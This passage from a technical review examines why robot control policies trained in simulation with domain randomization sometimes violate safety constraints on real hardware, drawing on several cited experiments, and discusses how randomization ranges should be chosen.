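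As and colleagues present the result as an application of the simulation lemma, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. The proof replaces real physics with simulated physics one transition at a time. Each replacement shifts the next state by $D_W$ on average, which changes the cost from then on by at most $L_C D_W$. An error at the first transition is weighted by $\gamma$, one at the second by $\gamma^2$, and so on, and these weights sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

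The same proof also limits how far the real cost can fall below the simulated one, which happens when the simulator overestimates danger. Errors in the two directions need not cancel, because training searches for policies that do well in simulation. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can perform well there by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. Training under a cost constraint can likewise favor behavior whose danger the simulator underestimates. Such underestimation was measured in simulated tests by As and colleagues.

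### Why long horizons loosen the bound

The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 9 for a discount factor of 0.9, 99 for 0.99 and 999 for 0.999. Over a longer horizon, simulator errors can occur at more steps, and each one has more time to add to the cost.

The constant $L_C$ can grow as well. With a discount factor of 0.99, starting in state 1 of the example costs 100, so $L_C$ rises from 10 to 100. The example's real cost then exceeds its simulated cost by 9.9, up from 0.9. The excess is still a sixth of the budget, because the budget grows in proportion and the simulator is wrong only once per episode. If a robot with the same $L_C$ met the same mismatch at every step, the mismatch term would be 99 × 100 × 0.1 = 990. Its total cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound would be useless.

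The size of $L_C$ depends mostly on whether the robot can recover. A small sideways displacement barely changes a walking robot's future cost on a flat floor, but it can change that cost greatly at the top of a staircase. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a similar effect in policies that learn by copying an expert. Their extra cost can grow with the square of the episode length, because one mistake puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more mistakes. The growth is linear if the training data include the expert's corrections in those situations and one wrong action adds only a limited amount to the expert's remaining cost.

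The lemma is harder to apply to the Unitree Go1, whose cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint passes 75 percent of its limit. Two almost identical poses on either side of that threshold therefore generally differ in expected total cost by about 1, which no finite $L_C$ allows. Engineers could replace the jump with a ramp, but a ramp 0.01 radians wide would have a slope of 100 per radian.

Even when the cost is smooth, engineers cannot calculate $L_C$ or $D_W$ without data from the real robot. For this reason, As and colleagues use the lemma to justify a penalty they estimate in simulation.

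### Wrong parameters

$D_W$ measures the size of a mismatch but not its source, which determines the remedy. The two main possible sources are wrong parameter values and missing physics.

A simulator with adequate equations can still differ from the real robot if its parameter values are wrong. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) gives a simple example in which a system's true mass is 2.0 but training draws the mass from 0.5 to 1.5, so training never samples the true value. Engineers can fix this by measuring the mass or extending the range.

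Sometimes the simulator includes a relevant parameter that the engineers hold fixed. In five of their six simulated test tasks, As and colleagues built in this error. In one, training keeps the length of a two-legged walker's torso constant while the test varies it. Randomizing torso length as well would bring the test conditions into training.

### Missing physics

When a simulator is missing some of the robot's physics, no parameter value makes it match the robot. The sixth task has this problem. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car on a simple bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one, and ignores the forces between the tires and the ground. They tested it on a more detailed model from *AMZ Driverless* (2019), which describes an autonomous racing car. That model includes tire forces, with coefficients that its designers fitted to experiments.

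*Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) gives the equations of a basic bicycle model of this kind. The car's heading changes at the rate

$$\dot\psi = \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $l_r$ is the distance from the center of mass to the rear axle, and the angle $\beta$ depends only on the steering angle and the positions of the axles. Dividing speed by turning rate gives the radius of the turn, $l_r/\sin\beta$, which doesn't depend on speed. The simulated car therefore follows its wheels around a corner however fast it goes. The equations contain no mass and no friction, so nothing in them can produce a skid.

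Real tires can supply only a limited sideways force. On a surface with a friction coefficient $\mu_f$ of 0.8, they can accelerate the car sideways at up to about 7.8 m/s². In a turn with a radius of 1 m, the car reaches that limit at 2.8 m/s. The bicycle model predicts that the car will make the turn without sliding even at 4 m/s, which would require a sideways acceleration of 16 m/s².

Polack and colleagues proposed trusting such a model only up to half of the friction limit, according to *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuver* (2021). In this turn, that means speeds below about 2 m/s. The missing physics may never affect a policy that drives slowly, but it will affect one that maximizes speed.

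Randomizing the axle positions, steering or throttle produces cars that differ in how sharply they turn and how strongly they accelerate, but none of them skid. As and colleagues found that even quadrupling the width of the throttle range did not bring the randomized policy within its budget on the detailed model.

### Which disturbances randomization can produce

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe this limit in general terms in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. They show that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as keeping the nominal environment and adding a torque at each joint.

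Suppose a single joint has the nominal equation $I\ddot q + b\,\dot q = \tau$, where $q$ is the joint angle, $I$ the inertia, $b$ the damping and $\tau$ the motor torque. Raising the inertia by $\Delta I$ and the damping by $\Delta b$ is equivalent to adding the torque $-\Delta I\,\ddot q - \Delta b\,\dot q$. However widely randomization varies the two coefficients, the extra torque always has this form. If the real joint also flexes like a spring with stiffness $k$, it produces a torque $-kq$, which depends on the angle. No choice of $\Delta I$ and $\Delta b$ reproduces that torque for all motions.

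The simulator's equations thus fix in advance the set of extra torques that randomization can produce. Cha and colleagues argue that a policy trained with randomization transfers only if the mismatch between the simulator and the real robot lies in this set. They list effects that simplified motor models leave out, including friction that changes with speed near standstill, hysteresis in the gears, and cogging, a torque that varies with the motor's position.

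One test of the argument added springs, which were absent from training, to the joints of a simulated TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid robot. The robot was commanded to walk forward at 0.8 m/s. Without the springs, policies trained with ordinary randomization averaged 0.42 m/s. With the springs, the policies from two of the three training runs collapsed, and the policy from the third made no progress.

Cha and colleagues also trained policies with a different kind of disturbance. In each episode, a small neural network with random weights added a torque that depended on the robot's state. These policies averaged 0.83 m/s without the springs and 0.36 m/s with them.

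The comparison exaggerates the effect of the springs on ordinary randomization, since those policies walked at only half the commanded speed even without springs. On the real robot, both kinds of policy walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, the policies from every training run with ordinary randomization fell, while all those trained with network torques stayed upright. Random networks produce a larger set of disturbances than ordinary randomization, but policies trained with them still lost more than half their speed with springs, which suggests that even this larger set leaves gaps.

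### When a parameter can stand in for missing physics

Researchers disagree about how much wide randomization ranges help when the simulator omits some of the physics. A different group's survey, also titled *Physical AI* (2026), concludes that neither narrow nor broad ranges cover unmodeled contact. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* recommends measuring a parameter before randomizing it, but its tests used correct equations and randomized only around the current estimate. It predicts that wide ranges will be most useful when the equations are wrong.

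Both views can be right, depending on whether some simulated environment is as demanding as the real one in the respect where they differ. Battery voltage is a favorable case. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that the voltage drops under heavy load, which immediately reduces the torque available to the joints, and that simulators rarely model this. If training draws one motor strength per episode, no simulated robot weakens mid-jump. But a policy that can jump with motors that are always 30 percent weaker will probably cope with a brief drop of the same size.

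A skidding car is an unfavorable case because the closest stand-in in simulation would be weaker steering, which teaches the policy the wrong response. Weaker steering also makes the car turn too wide, but in the bicycle model it widens the turn equally at every speed, so the policy learns to steer harder and has no reason to slow down. A real car whose front tires are already sliding needs to slow down, because steering harder doesn't help.

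### Telling the two errors apart

Engineers can distinguish wrong parameters from missing physics by fitting the simulator to the robot under several conditions. The Shanghai monograph recommends testing a fitted simulator at speeds, loads and contact points not in the fitting data. Calibration can correct wrong parameters, but it cannot add a twisting cable or soft gripper pad that the model omits.

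Suppose the springy joint has a true inertia of 1 kg·m² and a spring stiffness of 25 N·m per radian, but the simulator has no spring. If engineers swing the joint back and forth at 10 radians per second, a simulated inertia of 0.75 kg·m² reproduces the motion perfectly, even though both the inertia and the simulator's equation are wrong. At 20 radians per second, the best fit is 0.94. A true inertia would not change with speed, so the different fits show that the equation lacks a term. An engineer who tests only at 10 radians per second would center the randomization range on 0.75, and the resulting policy could meet its budget throughout that range yet exceed it when the real joint moves faster.

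## How often do randomized policies violate constraints in experiments?

Measured violation rates after randomized training range from under 1 percent to more than 50 percent, depending on what the researchers counted, which parameters they randomized, and how they trained the policy to respect its limit. Most of the numbers come from simulation, where researchers can test a policy in many altered environments without breaking anything. Hardware tests are few and small, but in some of them a policy that stayed within its limit in simulation exceeded it on the real robot.

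### Randomizing the parameter that changes, or a different one

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) compared randomization with other training methods on five simulated tasks. A cart had to swing up a pole, and a two-legged robot and a four-legged robot each had to walk and run. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. A step counted as a violation if the cart left a set stretch of its track, a joint of the two-legged robot moved too fast, or a joint of the four-legged robot bent too far. A policy could commit violations in 100 steps, a tenth of the episode, and still count as safe.

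The experiments used five trained policies for each method and task, and each policy ran for ten episodes in every test environment. The tests varied one parameter per robot. Pole length ranged from 0.75 to 1.25 (nominal value 1), the walker's torso length from 0.1 to 0.5 (nominal 0.3), and the quadruped's torso density from 500 to 1,500 (nominal 1,000).

Queeney and Benosman tried two forms of domain randomization. The matched form randomized the parameter varied in testing, but only over the middle half of the test range. The mismatched form randomized a different parameter: the pole's mass for the cart, and the ground friction for the legged robots. All methods used the same learning algorithm, which raises reward when the latest data are within the cost budget and lowers cost otherwise.

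The table counts each policy in each test environment as one case. Reward and cost are relative to ordinary safe training, which used only the nominal environment.

| Training method | Cases within budget | Relative reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, matched parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, mismatched parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
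| Risk-averse method (RAMU) | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with plain averaging | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

RAMU, Queeney and Benosman's own method, trains in one environment but gives extra weight to the worse possible outcomes of each step. In adversarial training, a second policy that tries to raise the cost chooses 5 percent of the actions.

Matched randomization earned the highest reward of the six methods, but it cut cost by only 28 percent, while RAMU and adversarial training cut it by about half. This might be expected of a method that maximizes average reward under an averaged constraint. The differences in the share of safe cases are less convincing. Each method's share comes from 25 policies, so one policy passing every test instead of failing every test would raise it by about 4 points, which is the whole gap between matched randomization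 and RAMU.

The choice of parameter to randomize mattered far more. Randomizing the wrong parameter raised the share of safe cases by only 4 percentage points over no randomization, while randomizing the right one raised it by 25.

Ordinary safe training may have come out near 50 percent because constrained training tends to push a policy's cost up to the limit. If the cost is exactly at the limit of 100 in the nominal environment and rises steadily with pole length, the policy breaks the limit with every longer pole but no shorter one. The test ranges were centered on the nominal values, so about half of the cases would fail.

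Matched randomization broke the limit in 24 percent of cases, but this figure alone is not enough to tell whether the failures occurred inside or outside the training range. If the test values were evenly spaced, half of them lay inside that range. The policies could then have failed in almost half of the environments outside the range and none inside it, or in almost half of the environments used for training and none outside, in which case averaging had hidden the violations.

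### Six simulated tasks with something left out

As and colleagues used three of the same tasks and three others, and made sure each test included a difference that training had not covered.

| Task | What the limit concerns | Randomized in training | Changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Cart position | Motor gear | Pole length |
| Two-legged walker | Joint velocity | Motor gear | Torso length |
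| Running quadruped | Joint angle | Gears that lift and extend the legs | Torso density, friction, yaw gear |
| Walking humanoid | Joint angle | Hip gears | Friction, knee gear |
| Navigation (PointGoal2) | Collisions and hazard zones | Motor gears | Mass, damping |
| Race car | Collisions and leaving the arena | Car parameters, including throttle | Tire forces and detailed motor dynamics |

Policies trained with domain randomization exceeded the cost budget on all six tasks, as did policies trained only in the nominal environment. SPiDR, the method proposed by As and colleagues, adds a penalty for simulator uncertainty to the cost and stayed within budget on all six. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the first four tasks in the table but exceeded the budget on the race car.

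As and colleagues drew test parameters at random and compared the average cost with the budget, so a policy could fail a task while staying within its limit in many of the individual environments. Their six failures in six tasks therefore can't be compared directly with the 55 percent of cases in which Queeney and Benosman found mismatched randomization safe.

As and colleagues also chose which differences to hide. Their tests show what happens when training omits a parameter that matters, but not how often engineers make that mistake. Some of the hidden differences were modest, though. In the navigation task, the robot was at most 5 percent heavier than in training and its damping at most 40 percent lower, and the motor gears stayed within their trained range.

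Another test used a method meant to keep nearly every episode within its cost budget, instead of only the average. The algorithm kept a running total of the cost in each episode, gave that total to the policy, and penalized the reward once the total exceeded the budget. Even with this stricter requirement in simulation, the policy trained with plain domain randomization exceeded its budget when balancing a pole under altered dynamics.

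### A race car and a quadruped

As and colleagues then ran simulation-trained policies, without further training, on a real remote-controlled race car and a real Unitree Go1. For both, the policy trained with domain randomization met its constraint in simulation but violated it on the hardware. They plot the costs and describe the violations as dramatic.

The race car had to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles. The cost at each step was the car's kinetic energy if it was inside an obstacle's radius, plus 1 if it was outside the arena. Driving into an obstacle at twice the speed therefore quadrupled the cost per step. A motion-capture system tracked the car, which started each of five trials from roughly the same place.

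Randomization preserved neither safety nor performance on the car. The randomized policy often overshot the goal, so it also scored lower on the task than SPiDR, whose policies drove more slowly. The overshooting is consistent with the simulator's bicycle model, in which cars never skid.

Engineers who expect the simulator to underestimate cost might train against a smaller budget. As and colleagues tried this on the race car with budgets of 7.5 and 0. Both reduced the cost on the real car, but neither brought it within the original limit.

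Part of the problem was that the algorithm had not found a zero-cost policy in the first place. Standard constrained methods struggle with zero budgets. One possible reason is that measured cost can't fall below zero, so with a budget of zero the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. A uniformly smaller budget also makes the policy cautious everywhere, including in situations that the simulator models well.

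The Go1 is the better test of whether a policy can keep its average performance but still violate safety constraints, because its performance held up. It followed commands of up to 0.45 m/s forward or backward, 0.2 m/s sideways and 1.3 radians per second of turning. Each command lasted 1,000 control steps, followed by roughly the reverse command for another 1,000. Every policy ran ten trials with the same command sequences.

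Both randomization and SPiDR earned less reward on the real Go1 than in simulation, by comparable amounts, but only the randomized policy violated the joint-angle constraint. Measuring only how well the robot followed its commands would have given no reason to prefer either policy. As and colleagues found the same pattern with a different learning algorithm, so the result isn't specific to one algorithm.

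Ten trials are enough to detect an average cost well above the budget, so the finding that this Go1 exceeded its budget is fairly solid. It is harder to generalize from, because the policies all ran on the same type of robot in the same laboratory. As and colleagues did repeat the training with five random seeds, which shows how much the result depends on chance during training. But a different floor, a heavier payload or more worn motors might have produced a larger violation or none. The cost counts steps near a joint's limit, and the published comparison does not relate those steps to leg collisions or damage.

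### Who ran the comparison

As and colleagues also tested RAMU with its default settings on the same Go1. RAMU followed the commands in only about 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. In Queeney and Benosman's simulations, RAMU had satisfied the constraint in 80 percent of cases.

The two results don't contradict each other. Queeney and Benosman designed RAMU for cases where engineers have only one training environment, and As and colleagues trained it that way, without domain randomization. They suspect this is why it fell, and they note that RAMU could be combined with domain randomization. RAMU might have walked well if trained across many environments, but the comparison didn't include that version.

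Both papers compare domain randomization with a new method of their own, and researchers rarely tune a baseline as much as their own method. As and colleagues set the weight of SPiDR's penalty partly through trials on the real robots, starting with a large weight and lowering it until the cost came close to the budget. The closest equivalent for domain randomization was testing two values of the tighter budget on the race car.

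This matters more for how large the gap is than for whether it exists. Two groups using different algorithms and competing methods both found that randomization often fails to satisfy a constraint under unfamiliar physics. However, neither group tested on hardware what a careful engineer would do next, which is to measure the real robot, correct the simulator and randomize around the corrected values.

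### One training distribution, violation rates from 0.5 to 53 percent

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the way training handles the limits. It trained another quadruped, the Unitree Go2, to cross stairs, platforms, slopes and rough ground using a map of the terrain ahead. It randomized ground friction between 0.5 and 1.25 and added noise to the sensor readings. It kept this randomization the same while changing how the policy learned to respect limits on joint torque, velocity and acceleration, sudden changes in action, and body tilt.

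Kordos and colleagues computed the share of control steps in which each joint exceeded each limit, and they reported the highest share. Their simulated results for five versions of the policy follow.

| How training handled the limits | Energy penalty | Violation rate (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Yes | 53.4% |
| Conventional reward with many terms for gait and smoothness | No | 13.3% |
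| Penalty subtracted from the reward | Yes | 1.9% |
| Constraints | No | 0.86% |
| Constraints | Yes | 0.50% |

Without limits, the policy learned to exploit inaccuracies in the simulator, and its worst joint exceeded a limit more than half the time. Randomizing friction did not prevent this, because a motion that overloads a motor can earn a high reward at every value of friction. The policy with the conventional reward kept its original training settings, which could have made the comparison unfair. Kordos and colleagues checked by training their own policy with those settings, and it performed almost identically.

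The last two rows use constraints as terminations instead of a Lagrange multiplier. Chane-Sane and colleagues introduced this method in 2024. When a step exceeds a limit, the algorithm treats the episode as though it had ended with some probability $\delta$, which grows with the size of the violation. It multiplies both the reward for that step and the value of future rewards by $1-\delta$, so if $\delta$ is 0.25, the policy loses a quarter of each. A violation therefore reduces the return most when the robot would otherwise have earned the most reward.

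Weighted penalties remain common in legged robotics. *CAP* (2026), which trains a humanoid for parkour, subtracts separate penalties for exceeding position, velocity and torque limits. *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) gives joint-limit violations a weight of −10 and following turning commands a weight of 0.5. It adds domain randomization because policies trained in simulation had been unreliable on the robot.

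For the Go2, the penalty greatly reduced violations, but not as much as constraints did. Kordos and colleagues tried three penalty weights, and only one produced a stable trot. That policy exceeded the torque limit about 15 times as often as the one trained with constraints and an energy penalty, and its largest excess, 37.8 N·m, was about 14 times as large as that policy's. A well-chosen penalty was enough for Mestres and colleagues' squatting humanoid, so the advantage of constraints may depend on the task and on how many weights the researchers try.

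### The same two policies on real obstacles

Both versions with constraints stayed below 1 percent in simulation. Kordos and colleagues also ran them on a real Go2 at a commanded speed of 1 m/s, making five runs on each course and counting any manual intervention as a failure.

| Course | Energy penalty | Completed runs | Violation rate (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | No | 5 of 5 | 0.7% |
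| Flat ground | Yes | 5 of 5 | 0.53% |
| 10 cm platform | Yes | 5 of 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 cm and 20 cm steps, then a ramp down | No | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| 10 cm and 20 cm steps, then a ramp down | Yes | 4 of 5 | 1.2% |
| Ramp up, then a 10 cm platform | No | 3 of 5 | 15.7% |
| Ramp up, then a 10 cm platform | Yes | 5 of 5 | 0.9% |

On flat ground, both policies exceeded limits about as often as in simulation. On the obstacle courses, the policy without the energy penalty exceeded a limit 16 to 18 times as often as in simulation, while the other policy's rate only about doubled. The ratios are approximate because the simulated terrain did not copy these courses.

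Failed runs could explain some of the high violation rates, because a stumbling robot strains its joints. But on the course with the upward ramp, the robot completed three of five runs, and the reported violation rate was 15.7 percent, with a spread of only 0.6 points. The spread would have been much wider if the successful runs had been free of violations.

Constraint compliance in simulation did little to predict this difference. In simulation, the policy that failed on hardware violated its limits in fewer than 1 percent of steps and crossed harder terrain than its more economical counterpart. Kordos and colleagues attribute its failure to its gait. It bounded, with all four feet off the ground 22 to 26 percent of the time, and a robot can't correct a badly timed landing while it is in the air. The other policy trotted and always kept at least one foot down.

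They tested this explanation in simulation by delaying the control signal by 20 milliseconds. The trotting policy's error in following the commanded velocity rose from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s, while the bounding policy's rose from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s. The randomization they list does not include a control delay, so training did not favor a gait that tolerates one. The trot came from an energy penalty unrelated to delay, so its safety benefit was partly luck.

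Even the better policy sometimes exceeded its limits. At 50 control steps per second, a rate of 0.5 percent for the worst joint and limit averages one step beyond the limit every four seconds. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far the limit is below the point of damage. Kordos and colleagues note that their method provides no formal guarantee while the robot is running.

### A biped whose limit apparently held

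Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, report a case in which a constraint still held on hardware. Their robot, Bolt, has no arms and two legs that end in points, so it can't stand still without balancing. They trained it with constraints as terminations, including a limit on the contact force at each foot, and randomized friction, masses, joint friction, control delay and other parameters.

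On the real robot, the average force on a foot was 90 percent of the robot's weight, with a spread of about 6 percentage points, at every walking speed. Roux and colleagues conclude that the force limit from training held in practice.

The average can't establish this. Over a steady walk, the forces on the two feet together must average the robot's weight, however hard the feet land, or the robot would rise or sink. If Bolt always has at least one foot on the ground and has both on the ground 11 percent of the time, an average of 1.11 feet are in contact, and each carries 1/1.11, or 90 percent, of the weight. The measured figure therefore depends on how much the steps overlap, and a foot could strike the ground at three times the robot's weight for a few milliseconds without changing it.

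The training limit applied to the force at each step, so a proper check would compare the highest forces with that limit. Roux and colleagues calculated the forces from joint motion and motor torques instead of measuring them at the feet, which makes short impacts harder to detect. Bolt may well have stayed within the limit. It also recovered when someone pulled away the carpet it was walking on, and a jumping version made more than 50 jumps in a row.

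Roux and colleagues found that the Bolt robot needed variation in joint friction and control delay to walk reliably, while varying the other parameters only made the policy more robust. Without accurate joint friction in training, Bolt lost its balance and collapsed as soon as they deployed the policy.

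## How should the randomization ranges be set, and when do they make a robot too cautious?

A randomization range should cover the conditions that the deployed robot will meet, and little else. If it leaves some of them out, the robot may exceed its safety limits in those conditions. If it includes much harsher conditions, a policy that can't tell which ones apply has to act as if the harshest might, which makes the robot slow. Engineers have several procedures for finding a range that avoids both problems, but they usually evaluate it by return or tracking accuracy and rarely by how often the robot exceeds a limit.

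### What a wide range costs in speed

Take a wheeled robot that has to stop within 1 m when an obstacle appears. If its brakes can use all the grip the floor offers, friction slows it at a rate $\mu_f g$, where $\mu_f$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The highest speed from which it can stop within a distance $s$ is

$$v = \sqrt{2\,\mu_f\,g\,s}.$$

A robot that must stop within 1 m can drive at up to 4.0 m/s on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but only 2.0 m/s if the coefficient is 0.2. If engineers randomize friction between these values and require the robot to stop in time on every floor, a policy that can't sense friction must stay at or below 2.0 m/s everywhere. On the high-friction floor, that is half the safe speed, and the robot stops in 25 cm. A policy with memory could test the grip and recover some of the lost speed.

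All of this loss comes from the low end of the friction range. Raising the lower limit from 0.2 to 0.6 lets the robot drive at 3.4 m/s, while raising the upper limit from 0.8 to 1.2 changes nothing. Randomizing the robot's mass doesn't reduce its speed either, because mass cancels out of the formula. A wide range therefore slows the robot only if it includes environments that require slower driving, and the loss grows steeply at the slippery end. Lowering the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.7 would reduce speed by 0.3 m/s, but lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 would reduce speed by 0.6 m/s, almost a third of the remaining speed.

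Under an averaged constraint, the upper end of the range matters as well. Suppose the robot may fail to stop in at most a tenth of runs, and friction is drawn uniformly from 0.2 to 0.8. The policy can then fail on the most slippery tenth of floors, those with friction below 0.26, so it drives at 2.3 m/s. If the engineers raise the upper end to 1.2, the most slippery tenth includes friction up to 0.30, and the policy speeds up to 2.4 m/s. On a floor with friction 0.28, the robot's stopping distance rises from 0.93 m to 1.07 m, and it hits the obstacle. Widening the range made the policy less cautious because it added only easy floors, which diluted the hard ones in the average.

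### Ranges in the wrong place

A narrow range makes the robot fast, but dangerous if real conditions fall outside it. A robot trained on friction coefficients from 0.6 to 0.8 drives at 3.4 m/s, and at that speed it needs 3 m to stop on a floor with a coefficient of 0.2.

Legged robots show the same problem. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) describes the effects of badly placed ranges on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. When the simulated payloads were heavier than the real one, the policy held the body too high, which moved the center of mass past the point of stability and tipped the robot over. When they were lighter, the robot crouched, which raised the risk of foot collisions, high joint torques and early wear. When simulated friction was too high, the policy relied on traction that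 the real floor didn't have, and the robot slipped and fell.

Danesh and colleagues illustrate these failures with images but give no rates, so we can't tell how often they happen. Their examples do show that being pessimistic about a parameter isn't always safe. Assuming low friction is cautious for braking, but assuming a heavy payload isn't cautious for walking, because overestimating and underestimating the payload both cause damage. For a parameter like that, engineers have to find the true value or cover both sides of it instead of shifting the range toward one end.

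Simulation tests won't expose a misplaced range if they draw from the same range as training, because the policy walks well in every environment the engineers check.

### Does a wider range restore safety?

When a policy violates its limits on the robot, a common response is to widen the ranges and train again. This didn't help As and colleagues with their simulated race car. They widened the range of the throttle, which controls how fast the car can drive, in three steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy exceeded its cost budget at every width.

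One explanation is missing physics, since a bicycle model cannot skid at any throttle setting. Another may be dilution, as in the braking example. All four ranges are centered on 0.5, so each step added as many weak cars as strong ones. Weak cars are slow and probably incur little cost, so the average cost in training may have hardly risen. Raising only the upper end of the ranges would help separate the two explanations. As and colleagues accept that larger ranges could improve safety in some problems, but argue that problems where safety must be ensured need deliberate pessimism.

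Cha and colleagues compared three widths of randomization to find ranges that let their humanoid, TOCABI, follow velocity commands accurately. They widened the ranges for friction, link mass, motor strength and delay together.

| Setting | Friction and link mass (multiple of default) | Motor constant | Control delay | Forward speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | ±10% | up to 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
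| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | ±20% | up to 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | ±30% | up to 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The reference figure matches the one Cha and colleagues give for a test in the simulator MuJoCo at a commanded 0.8 m/s, so the comparison probably comes from that test. The policies had trained in a different simulator, Isaac Gym. This change may explain why the narrow setting did worst, with an error 71 percent above the reference, since its policy had little practice with varied physics. The wide setting's error was 32 percent above the reference, which Cha and colleagues attribute to conservative behavior.

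The pattern matches what the braking example suggests, but the evidence is thin. The three settings performed differently only in forward speed, and they did about equally well at moving sideways and turning. The choice of test also matters more than the choice of range. In the trial where Cha and colleagues later added springs to the joints, the reference policies fell almost 0.4 m/s short of the same 0.8 m/s command even before the springs were added. Tracking error doesn't measure safety either, since a policy could follow its command closely while overloading a knee.

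A second experiment by the same group comes closer to measuring a violation rate. They simulated 2,048 robots with different parameters for 20 seconds each at a commanded 0.4 m/s. With parameters from the training ranges, 120 robots failed (5.9 percent). With ranges they describe as 10 percent wider, 216 failed (10.5 percent). Their listed test values change by more than that for some parameters, such as controller gains, which vary by 55 percent in either direction. A 10 percent step alone may therefore not explain the whole increase. The 120 failures inside the training ranges matter as much, because they happened under conditions the policy was trained for.

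### What each procedure optimizes

Engineers can set ranges by judgment, by measurement, by fitting to recorded data, or by letting an algorithm change them during training. The table lists the usual procedures and what researchers measured with each.

| Procedure | What goes in | What it optimizes | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuning | Judgment and trial runs | Tracking accuracy or return | Tracking error; for the race car, cost against a budget |
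| System identification, then narrow ranges | Measurements of the robot | Match to the measurements, then return | For linear systems, total cost and stability |
| Fitting $\mu$ to logged data | Recorded motion of the real robot | Probability of the recorded data, then return | Performance after transfer |
| Adapting $\mu$ during training | Trial runs, real or simulated | Return | Performance after transfer |
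| Curriculum | A schedule or a progress signal | Return | Return; for one quadruped, incidents in short hardware trials |
| Excluding unsolvable environments | A minimum return | Worst return over the rest | Worst return over the rest |

Of these experiments, only the race car test compared a safety cost with a budget, and the procedure failed there. The others may well produce safe robots, but their results don't show whether they do. A range that maximizes return can be poor for safety, as in the diluted braking example, where the wider range gave the faster robot.

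Hand-tuning is workable with few parameters. In an example from Lanier and colleagues, a cart balances a pole while an unknown force pushes on it. An engineer can widen the range of forces until the trained policy no longer attempts to balance the pole, then narrow it again. With many coefficients, floor layouts and events to set, the engineer has no single range to adjust, and each setting requires a new training run.

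### Measuring the robot first

Lee recommends identifying the dynamics that matter for the task as accurately as practical, then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty. These dynamics usually include masses, friction, damping, motor limits and delay. The engineer compares simulated and measured responses at the speeds the task requires, then tests the trained policy at the nominal values and at parameter settings that training didn't include. Lee offers this as advice for precise or fast tasks and gives no experiments. The linear-quadratic results of Fujinami and colleagues support it indirectly, since averaging over the region around an estimate was close to the best any method can do, given enough data and the right equations.

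In the braking example, measuring friction allows a higher speed limit. An engineer who knows only that friction is between 0.2 and 0.8 has to limit the robot to 2.0 m/s, but one who has measured it as 0.7, give or take 0.1, can allow 3.4 m/s with the same guarantee.

However, the measurement holds for only one floor on one day. A randomization range covers both what engineers may not know, such as the robot's true mass, and what changes, as when floors get wet, batteries drain, or customers add payloads. Measuring removes only the first kind of uncertainty. If the robot will sometimes cross a wet floor with friction 0.2, the range should include 0.2 no matter how precisely someone measured the dry floor. The alternative is to keep the robot off wet floors.

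Lee also recommends sampling parameters with plausible dependencies between them. A heavier payload, for example, usually raises a robot's inertia and shifts its center of mass. Sampling each parameter independently can produce a robot with the mass of a loaded machine and the inertia of an empty one, and Lee warns that such combinations can teach a policy the wrong lessons.

Drawing each parameter independently also makes dangerous combinations rare. Suppose a robot overshoots only when friction is in the lowest tenth of its range, payload in the highest tenth and brake strength in the lowest tenth. Then only one environment in a thousand is dangerous, which barely affects an averaged constraint. Widening all three ranges makes the conditions in that environment more extreme but no more common. In reality the three may well occur together, such as when a loaded robot with weak brakes goes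 down a wet ramp at the end of a shift.

### Fitting the distribution to logged data

Robots that already work produce logs, which record the state, the action and the next state at each step. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyze what happens when engineers fit the training distribution to such a log before they train the policy. They take $\mu$ to be a normal distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and choose both to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible:

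$$\max_{m,\,\Sigma}\;\sum_{(s,a,s')}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(m,\Sigma)}\big[p_\xi(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

For each recorded step, the expectation is the probability that a simulator with randomly drawn parameters would have produced the same next state. Fickinger and colleagues prove that as the log grows, the fitted mean approaches the robot's true parameter values and the spread shrinks to zero. The spread vanishes because a robot has one mass, and a mixture of masses can't match its recorded motion as well as the true mass does. With unlimited data, the method becomes system identification without randomization. With less data, some spread remains, but the theorems don't establish how many steps are enough.

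Earlier work had shown that the approach helps in practice. According to Fickinger and colleagues, DROPO, which fits both the mean and the spread, transferred better on standard benchmarks than uniform randomization and two other fitting methods. One of those methods, DROID, tunes the simulator to a single human demonstration.

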